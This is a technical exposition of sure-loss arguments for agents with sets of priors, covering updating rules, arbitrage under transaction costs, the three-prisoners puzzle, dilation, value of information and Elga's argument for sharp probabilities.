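Suppose the bookie buys a ticket from the agent today for $0.80. If the report is favourable, the bookie buys another for $0.90. If it is unfavourable, the bookie sells the ticket back for $0.05. After an unfavourable report, the agent has gained $0.75. After a favourable one, it has collected $1.70 and owes $2 if H happens, so it loses $0.30 if H happens and gains $1.70 if not. The agent's expected gain is $0.82 under the low model and $0.24 under the high model.

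The proof requires bounded bets and a finite number of rounds, so that the expected values exist and add up. Endless sequences of bets can behave differently. The proof also requires the agent to carry the same set of priors forward. If the agent dropped p halfway through, it could accept later bets with an expected loss under p.

The agent must also judge each bet as a change from its current position. An agent that follows the worst-case rule doesn't do this, so it will sell a ticket on H for $0.50 despite an expected loss under the high model, and the inequality fails for that round. Finally, the bookie's offers must depend only on events that the agent has also seen. If the bookie read the report first, its choice of offer would be evidence about H, and the agent would have to condition on it.

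### One surviving prior is enough

One prior is enough to rule out a sure loss. Suppose some p stays in the agent's set after every history that has positive probability under p. Then every bet the agent accepts has an expected value of zero or more under p, and so does the total. The agent may drop all its other priors along the way. It may also add new ones, since a larger set only makes it refuse more bets. If the agent in the example discarded its low model after either report, it would still avoid a sure loss, because every bet it accepted would have an expected value of zero or more under the high model.

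To avoid a sure loss, the agent needs all its bets to be acceptable under a single prior. When buying H at $0.60 was acceptable under one prior and buying not-H at $0.60 was acceptable under another, the two purchases together were a sure loss. The same thing can happen over time to an agent that keeps one model after a favourable report and another after an unfavourable one. Some ways of discarding models do expose the agent to a sure loss.

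A converse holds for finite trees, which have finitely many rounds, finitely many outcomes in each round and finitely many kinds of bet that the agent accepts at each point. If the bookie can't construct a sure loss, some distribution p gives every acceptable bet a conditional expected value of zero or more at every point that has positive probability under p. As in Walley's theorem, p need not be one of the agent's priors.

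To prove this, treat a bet X that the agent would accept after history h as a bet available today that pays X if h occurs and nothing otherwise. Any plan the bookie might follow is a combination of these bets with non-negative stakes, so the whole tree becomes a single round with a longer list of bets. By Walley's theorem, if no combination is a sure loss, there is a p such that

p(h) E_p(X | h) ≥ 0

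for every bet on the list. Wherever p(h) is positive, dividing by it gives the result.

Where p(h) is zero, the inequality holds however bad the bet is. Suppose the agent bets only after an unfavourable report, when it pays $1.10 for a certain dollar. It has no sure loss, because it loses nothing if the report is favourable, and a p that makes a favourable report certain satisfies the converse's condition. But the agent's priors give an unfavourable report positive probability, so the bookie has a quasi-sure arbitrage. To rule this out, every history that isn't polar must have positive probability under at least one of the supporting distributions. On a finite tree, a single distribution can cover all these histories, because the average of finitely many supporting distributions still satisfies the inequality.

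Walley's consistency condition for conditional prices avoids this problem by testing for losses only in outcomes where at least one of the bets is in effect. Miranda explains that any prices, however inconsistent, would pass a test over all outcomes if there were some outcome in which every bet was called off.

### Buying and selling prices over time

Suppose the agent keeps quoting a buying price bₜ and a selling price aₜ for the same gamble until it pays out. For any prior p in the agent's set, let Mₜ be the gamble's expected value under p, given everything that has happened by time t. Mₜ is a martingale, which means that its expected next value under p equals its current value. In the low model's row of the table, for instance, 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.10. The agent's buying price is the lowest of these expected values across its priors and its selling price is the highest, so bₜ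 ≤ Mₜ ≤ aₜ.

An agent that buys at bₜ and sells at aₜ does at least as well as it would by trading at Mₜ, and trading at a martingale has an expected gain of zero. Quotes with a martingale between them are therefore safe from sure loss, whether or not the agent derived them from a set of priors. Jouini and Kallal (1995) proved the corresponding theorem for arbitrage under one model in *Martingale and Arbitrage in securities markets with transaction cost*. A market with separate buying and selling prices is free of arbitrage exactly when some process between them is a martingale under a probability measure with the same null events as the model.

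Checking one step at a time is not enough when the two prices differ. *Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing under Transaction costs and Model uncertainty* (Bayraktar and Zhang, 2013) gives the following example, presented here as an agent's quotes.

| | Today | Tomorrow | The day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent buys at | $1 | $2 | $3.50 |
| Agent sells at | $3 | $4 | $5 |

A bookie who buys today and sells back tomorrow loses $1, and one who buys tomorrow and sells back the day after loses $0.50. Selling first and buying back later loses even more. But if a bookie buys today for $3 and sells back the day after tomorrow for $3.50, the agent is certain to lose $0.50. No martingale fits between these quotes, because it would have to start at $3 or less and end at $3.50 or more.

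An agent that updates prior by prior never produces such quotes. If its buying price will be at least c whatever it learns, the gamble's expected value is at least c under every prior, so its buying price today is at least c. In the example, the agent is certain to buy at $3.50 the day after tomorrow, so it should be willing to pay at least $3.50 today.

For a market with one stock and many models, Bayraktar and Zhang prove a version of the First Fundamental Theorem. The only change from the original is that each pricing measure must make some process between the buying and selling prices a martingale, instead of the stock price itself. They construct this process in two passes. The first works backwards and improves each quote to allow for later opportunities. In the example, a trader who can sell tomorrow for $2 is certain of getting $3.50 by waiting, so the first pass raises tomorrow's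 selling price from $2 to $3.50 and today's from $1 to $3.50. Today's improved selling price is then higher than the $3 at which the trader can buy, so there is an arbitrage. If the improved quotes never cross like this, the second pass works forwards and picks a martingale that stays between them. With several stocks, the theorem needs a stricter no-arbitrage condition and a gap between the buying and selling prices.

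*Consistent Price Systems under Model Uncertainty* (Bouchard and Nutz, 2014) uses a stronger condition that makes the backward pass unnecessary. It forbids any position whose liquidation value is sure to rise. For example, at the table's quotes for today and tomorrow, someone who holds one unit and owes $2 would be $1 short if they sold the unit today, but would be certain to clear the debt if they sold it tomorrow. Bayraktar and Zhang find the condition too strong, because it rules out these quotes even though nobody who starts with nothing can make a riskless profit from them. An agent that updates prior by prior satisfies even this stronger condition, since its buying price is never certain to rise and its selling price is never certain to fall.

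### From one period to many

If the buying and selling prices are the same, checking each period separately does work. A trader can close a position at the end of each period and reopen it at no cost, so the total gain is the sum of the one-period gains. Bouchard and Nutz use this to extend their theorem from one period to many.

Bouchard and Nutz start with a convex set 𝒫ₜ(ω) of distributions for the next step at each point ω that the market could reach at date t. Choosing one distribution from each set and multiplying along each path gives a prior for the whole sequence, written P₀ ⊗ P₁ ⊗ … ⊗ P_{T−1}. The set 𝒫 contains every prior built this way. They prove that NA(𝒫) holds exactly when, at each date, the points where the next period allows an arbitrage form a polar event.

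One direction is simple. If some prior gives these points positive probability, a trader can wait until the market reaches one of them and then carry out the one-period arbitrage. This happens in Blanchard and Carassus's two-period example, where a stock that has stayed at $2 is certain to rise to $3.

The other direction requires a martingale measure that dominates a given prior P. In the first period, the one-period theorem gives a martingale measure Q₀ that dominates P₀, and a distribution P̂₀ in 𝒫₀ that dominates Q₀. Since Q₀ may put positive probability on sets that have probability zero under P₀, the next step has to work at all points except a set that has probability zero under P̂₀. At each of these points the one-period theorem gives another pair, and the process continues to the last date. Multiplying the Qs gives the required measure, after an adjustment if some expected prices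 are infinite. Multiplying the P̂s gives a distribution that dominates it, which belongs to 𝒫 because 𝒫 contains every combination of its one-step distributions.

### Rectangular sets

A set of priors is rectangular if it contains every recombination of its members' one-step forecasts. Bouchard and Nutz's sets are rectangular by construction, and so are those of Blanchard and Carassus. The agent's set in the example with the report is not rectangular. One recombination takes the low model's probability of 0.20 for a favourable report, the high model's forecast of 0.90 for H after a favourable report and the low model's forecast of 0.05 for H after an unfavourable one, but no mixture of the two models gives all three numbers.

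The difference affects the agent's prices. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the report is right, meaning that H follows a favourable report or does not follow an unfavourable one. The probability that the report is right is 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.82 under the low model and 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.68 under the high model. Under the recombination above, it is 0.94. The opposite recombination, with probabilities of 0.60 for a favourable report, 0.30 for H after it and 0.65 for H after an unfavourable one, gives 0.32. Adding all the recombinations widens the range from 0.68–0.82 to 0.32–0.94, so the agent's buying price falls from $0.68 to $0.32.

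The agent would also be committed to the price of $0.32 if it had named only its one-step prices. After a favourable report, the ticket is worth at least $0.30, and after an unfavourable one at least $0.35. The lower expectation of these two amounts today is 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.35 = $0.32. Walley calls this backward calculation marginal extension, and it gives the most cautious prices consistent with the one-step prices. The agent can pay $0.68 only because it knows which forecasts go together.

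On a finite tree, this difference doesn't affect whether NA(𝒫) holds, provided that a recombination uses a prior's forecast only at points that the prior can reach. If a recombination gives a path positive probability, its forecast for the last step comes from some prior p in the original set. Since p reaches the point before that step with positive probability and gives the step itself positive probability, it gives the whole path positive probability. Recombining therefore makes no new paths possible, and it makes none impossible because the original priors are still in the set. So the polar events stay the same, and so does NA(𝒫), which depends on the priors only through those events.

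With infinitely many outcomes, recombining priors can change which events are polar. Suppose the first outcome is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under every prior, and for each number θ in that range there is one prior under which the second outcome is certain to be θ. Then the two outcomes have probability zero of being equal under every prior. But if the priors are recombined so that the forecast after a first outcome of x is the one with θ = x, the two outcomes are certain to be equal.

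The agent's own safety doesn't depend on rectangularity. The iterated-expectation proof considers each prior separately, so it works for any set.

### Linking present and conditional prices

Williams and Walley asked when an agent's present prices are consistent with its conditional prices. A conditional price is what the agent would pay now for a bet that is cancelled and refunded unless some event B happens.

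Miranda illustrates this with a race between three horses. The agent's lower probabilities are 0.10 that horse a wins, 0.25 that b wins and 0.30 that c wins. They are 0.40 for "a or b", 0.60 for "a or c" and 0.70 for "b or c". Among the distributions that satisfy these limits, the lowest probability that horse a wins, given that c loses, is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20. The highest is 0.30/0.55, about 0.55.

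Suppose the agent would nevertheless pay $0.60 for a $1 ticket on a that is called off if c wins. The bookie can then sell the agent 100 of these conditional tickets, 40 tickets on "b or c" at $0.70 each, and 60 tickets on b at $0.25 each.

| Winner | 40 on "b or c" | 60 on b | 100 conditional tickets on a | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −$28 | −$15 | +$40 | −$3 |
| b | +$12 | +$45 | −$60 | −$3 |
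| c | +$12 | −$15 | $0 | −$3 |

A conditional price of $0.30 would be inconsistent, though it would not lead to a sure loss. Combined with the lower probability of 0.40 for "a or b", it would commit the agent to paying 0.30 × 0.40 = $0.12 for an ordinary ticket on a, but the agent has named a price of $0.10 for that ticket. Both theories rule out this kind of inconsistency as well as sure loss.

The generalised Bayes rule gives the consistent price. It sets the agent's conditional buying price for a gamble f at the number μ for which a bet that pays f − μ if B happens, and nothing otherwise, has a lower expectation of zero. If the lower probability of B is positive, there is only one such number, and it is the smallest expected value of f that results from updating each prior on B. If the lower probability of B is zero, several conditional prices can be consistent with the present ones, and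 the most cautious is the least f can pay when B happens.

The prices so far are all for bets made today. Walley connects them to later bets with an updating principle. Under this principle, the agent would accept a bet after learning B and nothing else if and only if it would accept the same bet today on the condition that the bet is called off unless B happens. The bookie could then sell the agent its first 100 tickets before the race and offer the tickets on a only after learning that c had lost.

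With infinitely many outcomes, the two theories can disagree. *Conglomerable coherence* (Miranda and Zaffalon) traces the main difference to a puzzle that de Finetti discovered in 1930. If probabilities are only finitely additive, the expected value of a gamble can lie outside the range of its conditional expected values. For example, suppose an agent knows nothing about two whole numbers m and n, and gives every particular value of either one probability zero, even after learning the other. By symmetry, it prices a ticket that pays $1 if m is greater than n at $0.50. But once it learns n, it will pay up to $1 for the ticket, because only finitely many values of m would make the ticket lose, and their total probability is zero. A bookie can buy the ticket from the agent for $0.50 today and sell it back for $0.99 after the agent learns n, so the agent loses $0.49 whatever the numbers are.

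Williams's theory permits these prices because it covers only finite combinations of bets, and the bookie's plan uses a different bet for each value of n. Walley rules them out by requiring conglomerability, which means that an agent that would accept a gamble whatever it observed must also accept it now. The law of iterated expectations fails for the agent with the two numbers, since 0.50 isn't an average of conditional probabilities that all equal 1. The safety proof therefore needs countably additive priors if a round can have infinitely many outcomes.

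Zaffalon and Miranda (2013), in *Probability and time*, defend conglomerability on the grounds of consistency over time. If an agent assumes that its present conditional beliefs will determine its future behaviour, then without conglomerability its present and future behaviour can contradict each other. Miranda and Zaffalon later show that Walley's own condition doesn't capture everything that conglomerability implies. It does capture everything when each observation refines the previous ones, as it does for an agent that remembers every outcome in a sequence of bets.

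Troffaes and Goldstein (2013), in *A Note on the Temporal Sure Preference Principle*, object that real agents seldom fix their future beliefs in advance. People rethink old evidence and learn things they could not have listed beforehand, and probability theory doesn't require their later prices to match their earlier conditional ones. Troffaes and Goldstein propose a weaker link between present and future, which is that an agent sure it will prefer U to W later should not strictly prefer W to U now. For example, an agent that is certain to value a ticket at less than $0.40 tomorrow should not prefer the ticket to $0.40 today. They don't consider even this a universal requirement of rationality, since an agent may expect to forget something or become less reliable.

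Their objection applies to the assumption that the agent will update prior by prior, but an agent can be safe from sure loss without that assumption. Its set of priors may change in ways it can't foresee, provided that one prior survives every change and that, under that prior, the changes carry no information about the outcomes of the bets.

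## Which ways of updating and choosing let a bookie win for sure?

An agent that updates prior by prior and chooses by the unanimity rule is safe from sure loss over a sequence of bets, because a single prior then supports all the bets it accepts. Some other ways of updating don't protect the agent. The worst-case rule doesn't either, even if the agent updates prior by prior.

### The three prisoners

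Three prisoners, A, B and C, face execution, but one, picked at random, will be pardoned. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die. The guard knows who will be pardoned and never lies, and he names B. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) uses this old puzzle to compare three ways of updating A's chance of a pardon, which was 1/3 before the guard spoke.

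If B or C has the pardon, the guard has no choice about whom to name. If A has it, he can name either, and nobody knows his habits. Let d be the probability that he names B in that case. The set of priors contains one prior for every d from 0 to 1. The guard names B with probability (1 + d)/3, of which 1/3 comes from the case where C has the pardon and d/3 from the case where A does. By Bayes' rule, A's chance after hearing "B" is

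(d/3) ÷ ((1 + d)/3) = d/(1 + d),

which ranges from 0 to 1/2. If the guard names C, 1 − d replaces d and the range is the same.

Dempster's rule comes from the theory of belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Under this rule, the upper probability of an event given some evidence is

(largest probability of the event and the evidence together) ÷ (largest probability of the evidence),

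where different priors may supply the two maxima. The lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability of the opposite event. For A's pardon, the upper probability is (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. The upper probability of A's execution is also 1/2, so A's chance is exactly 1/2.

Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed the geometric rule in 1977 as an alternative. It divides the smallest probability that the event and the evidence both occur by the smallest probability of the evidence. The smallest probability that the guard names B is 1/3, and the smallest probability that he names B and A dies is also 1/3. The lower probability of A's execution is therefore 1, so A is certain to die under this rule.

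| Updating rule | Before | After "B" | After "C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior by prior | 1/3 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Dempster's | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Geometric | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

A bookie who knows nothing about the pardon or the guard can exploit the last two rules with a ticket that pays $1 if A is pardoned. An agent that uses Dempster's rule will sell the ticket for $0.34 before the guard speaks. Afterwards it values the ticket at $0.50, so it will buy it back for $0.49 and lose $0.15, whichever name the guard gives. An agent that uses the geometric rule will buy the ticket for $0.33 before the guard speaks and sell it back for $0.01 afterwards, so it is certain to lose $0.32.

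The guard is most likely to say "B" if d is 1 and "C" if d is 0. Dempster's rule has the same effect here as keeping only d = 1 after "B" and only d = 0 after "C", so no prior is kept in both cases. The geometric rule has the same effect as keeping only the value of d that made the answer least likely. Under any single value of d, A's chances after the two answers average to 1/3, weighted by how likely each answer is.

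The prior-by-prior ranges can also mislead, and Gong and Meng warn against treating every pair of values in the two ranges as possible. If A's chance after "B" is x, his chance after "C" must be (1 − 2x)/(2 − 3x), so it can't be 0 after both answers or 1/2 after both. An agent could avoid the sure loss by assuming that the guard picks at random, which keeps A's chance at 1/3, but nothing in the story supports that assumption.

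### How the three rules compare in general

Gong and Meng define a sure loss as occurring when the new range for an event is always entirely above the old one, or always entirely below it, whatever the agent learns. They prove that prior-by-prior updating avoids both sure loss and contraction, where the range narrows whatever the agent learns. However, its range always contains the ranges given by the other two rules, so it is the widest of the three.

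Dempster's rule and the geometric rule can also contradict each other. If there are two possible observations and one rule widens the probability range for an event whichever is observed, the other rule must narrow it in both cases.

The best argument for Dempster's rule is that it lets an agent learn even when it starts from complete ignorance. If an agent's probability range for an event is 0 to 1, prior-by-prior updating and the geometric rule both leave it there after any evidence with positive lower probability. Gong and Meng discuss an example by Andrew Gelman in which a champion boxer fights a champion wrestler and the agent has no idea who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness then reports either that the coin and the fight matched (heads and the boxer won, or tails and the wrestler won) or that they didn't. Under Dempster's rule, the agent's probability that the boxer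 won becomes exactly 1/2 after either report.

This contraction doesn't let a bookie win for sure, because a distribution that treats the fight as a second fair coin, independent of the first, supports all the agent's prices. But if the agent's price will be $0.50 whatever the witness reports, the agent seems to have no reason not to set it at $0.50 already. Gong and Meng think the right answer depends on what the report means. If the witness has learned that the coin decided the fight, 1/2 is reasonable. If the witness only saw both results and noticed that they matched, the agent still knows nothing about the boxer.

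Relying on raw averages can cause the same kind of loss, as Gong and Meng show with Simpson's paradox. Suppose a new treatment cures 90 per cent of mild cases and 40 per cent of severe ones, while the standard treatment cures 80 and 30 per cent. If four-fifths of the patients on the new treatment were severe cases and four-fifths of those on the standard treatment were mild, the overall cure rates are 50 and 70 per cent. An agent that relies on these overall rates holds a ticket that pays $1 if a patient on the new treatment recovers. It will pay $0.19 to exchange this for a ticket on an equally ill patient on the standard treatment. When it learns how ill the two patients are, it will pay $0.09 to change back, which leaves it with its original ticket and a loss of $0.28.

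### Statistical validity

An agent can also avoid this kind of loss without following a particular updating rule. Martin (2022), in *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results*, considers any procedure that turns data into lower and upper probabilities. Such a procedure is valid if it rarely gives a low upper probability to something true. More precisely, for every event A and threshold α, the probability that A is true but receives an upper probability of α or less must be at most α under every prior in the set.

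Both exploitable rules fail this test in the prisoner example. The geometric rule always gives A's pardon an upper probability of 0, but A receives the pardon with probability 1/3. Dempster's rule always gives A's execution an upper probability of 1/2, but A is executed with probability 2/3.

For the general proof, suppose the upper probability of A always ends up at α or less, although some prior gave A a probability greater than α. Under that prior, the probability that A is true and receives an upper probability of α or less is greater than α, so the procedure isn't valid. A valid procedure therefore avoids contraction as well as sure loss.

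Martin defines sure loss as Gong and Meng do, so the result covers a bookie who trades one ticket before and after the data arrive, but not every combination of bets. Prior-by-prior updating is valid, but Martin finds it inefficient. In his running example, it gives less informative answers than a method that ignores the prior information.

### A coin toss that widens the range

Prior-by-prior updating often causes dilation, where the range for an event widens whatever the agent learns. The statistician I. J. Good pointed this out in 1974. Gong and Meng argue that dilation isn't a problem for an agent that treats the ends of its range as betting prices, because a wider range only makes the agent decline some bets. A wider range has only this effect under the unanimity rule, but not under the worst-case rule.

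Let Y be the toss of a fair coin, and let X be an event that is independent of the coin and has a probability q between 0.10 and 0.90. A ticket pays $1 if X and Y agree, meaning that X happens and the coin lands heads, or X doesn't happen and the coin lands tails. Before the toss, the ticket wins with probability

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½,

whatever q is. After heads, the ticket is a bet on X and wins with probability q. After tails, it is a bet against X and wins with probability 1 − q. In both cases the range is now 0.10 to 0.90. The agent hasn't made a mistake in updating. The coin's fairness had made its ignorance about X irrelevant, and once the coin has landed, that ignorance matters.

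Suppose a bookie offers the ticket for $0.49 before the toss and offers to buy it back for $0.11 afterwards.

| | Unanimity rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss, at $0.49 | buys | buys |
| After heads, offered $0.11 | keeps the ticket | sells |
| After tails, offered $0.11 | keeps the ticket | sells |
| Result | owns a ticket that cost $0.49 | loses $0.38 for certain |

Under the unanimity rule, the agent won't sell for less than $0.90, because one of its priors gives the ticket a 90 per cent chance of winning. Under the worst-case rule, the agent sells for $0.11, because that is more than the ticket's lower expectation of $0.10. It still sells if it takes into account the $0.49 it paid, because it prefers a certain loss of $0.38 to a worst expected loss of $0.39 from keeping the ticket. The bookie can also trade in the other direction by buying the ticket for $0.51 and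 selling it back for $0.89.

Both agents update prior by prior, so the difference comes from how they choose. Selling the ticket at $0.11 avoids an expected loss only if its chance of winning is at most 0.11. So q must be at most 0.11 after heads and at least 0.89 after tails, and no single prior satisfies both. Maximality and E-admissibility also permit both sales, but they allow the agent to keep the ticket instead.

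### Looking ahead

A worst-case agent can avoid this loss if it knows that the bookie will come back with the second offer. It can work out that it will sell at $0.11 whatever the coin shows, so buying at $0.49 would lose it $0.38, and it declines. But it would also decline to buy at $0.30, even though buying the ticket and keeping it has an expected gain of $0.20 under every prior.

Suppose the agent already owns the ticket and expects the bookie's offer of $0.11. If it doesn't see the coin, it keeps the ticket, which it values at $0.50. If it sees the coin, it will sell the ticket for $0.11. So it would pay up to $0.39 not to find out how the coin landed.

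A bookie who controls the announcement can exploit this without knowing the result. If the bookie charges $0.38 to keep the coin hidden, the agent pays. It still has its ticket, but it is $0.38 poorer in every outcome than if it had never met the bookie. Looking ahead protects the agent from losing money on the ticket but exposes it to a different sure loss. A unanimity agent has no reason to pay, because it would keep the ticket anyway.

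### Is it irrational to avoid information?

Daniel Ellsberg made famous a common pattern of preferences about urns whose composition is partly unknown. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) reject the view that such preferences are rational. They argue that anyone who accepts these preferences must also accept an aversion to information and a sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs, which they consider absurd.

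In one example, a ball is drawn from an urn that holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent can choose immediately between a bet that pays $10 if the ball is black or yellow and one that pays $10 if it is red or yellow. It can also wait to learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, the agent gets $10. If not, the agent chooses between a bet that pays $10 if the ball is black and one that pays $10 if it is red.

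A worst-case agent that chooses immediately takes "red or yellow", which wins with probability 2/3, over "black or yellow", which might win with a probability of only 1/3. If it waits and learns that the ball isn't yellow, the probability of black ranges from 1/3 to 1 and that of red from 0 to 2/3, so it chooses black. Waiting therefore leads it to the "black or yellow" bet it wanted to avoid. An agent that foresees this will choose immediately, and would pay up to $3.33 to do so.

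*Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Siniscalchi, 2009) replies that waiting brings information but also takes away the agent's power to settle the later choice now. If the agent could commit itself to red and then wait, it would be indifferent between waiting and choosing immediately. So it is paying to keep its commitment to red, and in Siniscalchi's view the information itself has positive value.

Siniscalchi sees this as part of a general trade-off. A theory can't allow every attitude to unknown probabilities and also satisfy both consequentialism (a choice depends only on what can still happen) and dynamic consistency (the agent is willing to carry out the plan it judged best at the start). On this view, if the agent is still content with its choices after careful reflection, critics who dislike one way of making the trade-off are only expressing their own preferences. Siniscalchi does agree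 with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that failing to look ahead is irrational, because it can lead to choices that are worse in every outcome.

The reply is right about why the agent avoids information, but the bookie can still charge the agent for withholding it. The agent values money, and the payment leaves it with less money in every outcome, so paying is a fault by the agent's own standards, even if nobody else has any right to object to its attitude to uncertainty.

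### Committing to a plan

If the agent can commit itself, it can compare complete plans before the toss.

| Plan | Lowest expected result |
|---|---|
| Buy at $0.49 and keep the ticket | +$0.01 |
| Don't buy | $0 |
| Buy, then sell at $0.11 whatever the coin shows | −$0.38 |
| Buy, then sell at $0.11 only after heads, or only after tails | −$0.385 |

Under the worst-case rule, the agent chooses to buy the ticket and keep it, and it is safe if it follows through. In general, following the best plan avoids a sure loss, because doing nothing guarantees zero. The best plan therefore has a lower expectation of at least zero, while a plan that was certain to lose would have a negative one. If the bookie makes an offer that the agent didn't foresee, the agent can work out what it would have planned for that offer at the start. The infra-Bayesian update, which comes from a theory of learning with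 sets of models, serves a similar purpose by keeping track of what the agent would have received if it had observed something else.

Information can't harm an agent that chooses a whole plan in advance, because the agent can always choose a plan that ignores it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) proves that perfect information never has negative value for such an agent. It also finds that information can be worth more under the worst-case rule than under any prior in the set.

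For example, suppose the agent whose probability for H ranges from 0.10 to 0.80 must either buy or sell a ticket on H at $0.50. If it knew whether H was true, it would gain $0.50 for certain. Otherwise, its better option is to sell, which has a lower expectation of −$0.30. It would therefore pay up to $0.80 for the answer, though the answer is worth at most $0.50 under any prior in its set. If the agent can toss a coin to decide, its expected value without the answer is zero under every prior, and the most it will pay falls to $0.50.

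Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain the conflict between planning and updating with two games. In both, an imaginary opponent picks the distribution from the agent's set that is worst for the agent. In the first game, the opponent picks before anyone sees the evidence, and the agent should follow the worst-case plan it made in advance. In the second, the opponent picks afterwards, and the agent should update prior by prior and then apply the worst-case rule. With the coin ticket, an opponent who moves after the toss can choose q = 0.10 after heads and q = 0.90 after tails. An opponent who moves before the toss must choose one value, and the ticket is then worth $0.50. The agent that loses $0.38 buys the ticket as if it were playing the first game and sells it as if it were playing the second.

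Sometimes the best plan is to ignore the evidence. Suppose an event has probability 2/3, and an agent sees a signal that might be related to the event in any way, then must predict whether the event will happen. If the agent plans ahead, it always predicts that the event will happen and is wrong a third of the time. If it updates on the signal, its range for the event's probability becomes 0 to 1 whatever the signal was, so it tosses a coin to decide and is wrong half the time. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) compares ignoring the signal to doctors ignoring a patient's address.

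In general, some best plan ignores the evidence if, for every prior in the agent's set, the set includes a prior that gives the outcome that matters the same distribution and makes the evidence independent of that outcome. The coin ticket meets this condition because every prior gives the ticket a 1/2 probability of winning, and when q is 1/2, the coin is independent of whether the ticket wins.

In other cases, the agent should neither ignore the evidence nor simply update on it. Grünwald and Halpern use the Monty Hall problem, which has the same structure as the three prisoners. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching wins with probability 2/3 whatever the host's habits, so always switching is the best plan even if it costs a small fee. An agent that ignores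 which door the host opened will keep its first door to save the fee. An agent that updates prior by prior and can randomise will switch only about half the time, which reduces its overall chance of winning to about 1/2.

Following a plan means giving up consequentialism. After heads, the committed agent refuses to sell the ticket for $0.11, but an agent with the same beliefs that first saw the ticket after the toss would pay no more than $0.10 for it. To Al-Najjar and Weinstein, this dependence on past actions looks like honouring sunk costs, but an agent that wants to avoid sure losses can reasonably accept it. The unanimity rule involves a similar dependence, since the agent refuses to sell at $0.11 only because it already owns the ticket.

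### Making the set rectangular

The agent can keep the worst-case rule without committing to a plan if it changes its set of priors. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) considers an agent that follows the worst-case rule at every point in a finite tree of events, all of which it considers possible. The paper proves that this agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates prior by prior. Dynamic consistency here means that if the agent will prefer one option to another whatever it learns next, it prefers that option now. The agent's preferences about the coin ticket violate this, because it prefers $0.11 to the ticket after either result but prefers the ticket before the toss.

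To make the set rectangular, the agent must add priors that combine a fair coin with any value of q after heads and any other value after tails. With 0.10 after heads and 0.90 after tails, the ticket's probability of winning is

½(0.10) + ½(1 − 0.90) = 0.10.

The opposite combination gives 0.90. The range before the toss is now 0.10 to 0.90, the same as after it, so the agent won't pay $0.49 for the ticket. If it already owns the ticket, it has no reason to avoid seeing the coin, since it would sell the ticket for $0.11 either way.

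But the priors that the agent added to its set make X depend on the coin, and the agent knew that X didn't. The agent will now sell for $0.11 a ticket worth $0.50 under every one of its original priors. That is a poor trade by its original beliefs, but it isn't a sure loss, because the ticket might not win.

Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, defend a cautious version of this remedy. They treat the priors as a group of experts and add only enough new ones to form the smallest rectangular set that contains the original group. For the coin ticket, even this set has the full range of 0.10 to 0.90. Grünwald and Halpern show that a rectangular set always makes updating agree with planning in their two-step setting, but some non-rectangular sets do too. An agent facing a particular series of bets may therefore not need to enlarge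 its set.

Rectangularity also depends on the order in which the agent learns things. If the agent learned X before the coin, its original set would already be rectangular, since the coin is fair whether or not X happens. The enlarged set is rectangular only if the coin comes first. If an agent with the enlarged set learns X first, it values a ticket on heads at exactly $0.50 beforehand. Afterwards, its probability of heads ranges from 0.10 to 0.90 whether or not X happened, because the added priors allow the coin and X to be related. A bookie can sell the agent the ticket for $0.49, reveal whether X happened and buy the ticket back for $0.11, so the agent again loses $0.38 for certain.

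## Must an agent with a set of priors pass up sure gains?

The caution that protects a unanimity agent from sure loss can also make it turn down sure gains. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) uses such an example to argue that a perfectly rational agent would never have a set of priors.

A bookie offers the agent two bets, one straight after the other.

| | H happens | H doesn't happen |
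|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |

The agent knows from the start that both offers are coming, cares only about money and learns nothing about H in between. Accepting bet A is the same as selling the bookie 25 tickets on H for $0.60 each, and accepting bet B is the same as buying 25 tickets for $0.40 each. The bookie pays $0.20 more per ticket than it charges, so it loses $5 if the agent accepts both bets.

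If H has probability p, the expected gain is 15 − 25p from bet A and 25p − 10 from bet B. An agent with a single prior accepts A if p is below 0.60 and B if p is above 0.40, so it always accepts at least one. It needn't accept both, because an agent confident of H expects to do better with B alone.

For the agent whose probability for H ranges from 0.10 to 0.80, the expected gain ranges from −$5 to +$12.50 on A and from −$7.50 to +$10 on B. If the agent may refuse any bet that one of its priors disfavours, it may refuse both and end up with nothing, though it could have had $5 for certain by accepting both. Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational agent would do this.

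### A forgone gain is not a sure loss

An agent that refuses both bets ends up with the money it started with. This is consistent with Walley's theorem, which concerns only the bets that an agent accepts. De Finetti and Savage made a similar complaint with their 200 tickets, but their agent could buy the profitable tickets as a package, whereas Elga's bookie never offers the two bets as a package.

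To an agent that values every dollar equally, missing a certain $5 is as bad as losing $5. Anyone who faults an agent for a sure loss because it could have foreseen and avoided the loss should also fault it for passing up a sure gain. But the two differ in whether a bookie can exploit the agent. A bookie can repeat the bets that cause a sure loss until the agent has no money left, whereas a bookie who keeps offering bets A and B gains nothing when the agent refuses and loses $5 whenever it accepts both.

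In *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, Sud (2013) reports another difference, which the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg pointed out. When an agent with one prior falls for a Dutch book, the bets reveal a conflict in its views about which bets are fair. An agent with a set of priors may have no view about whether bet A is fair, so its refusals may show that it needs a better way of choosing, but not that anything is wrong with its beliefs.

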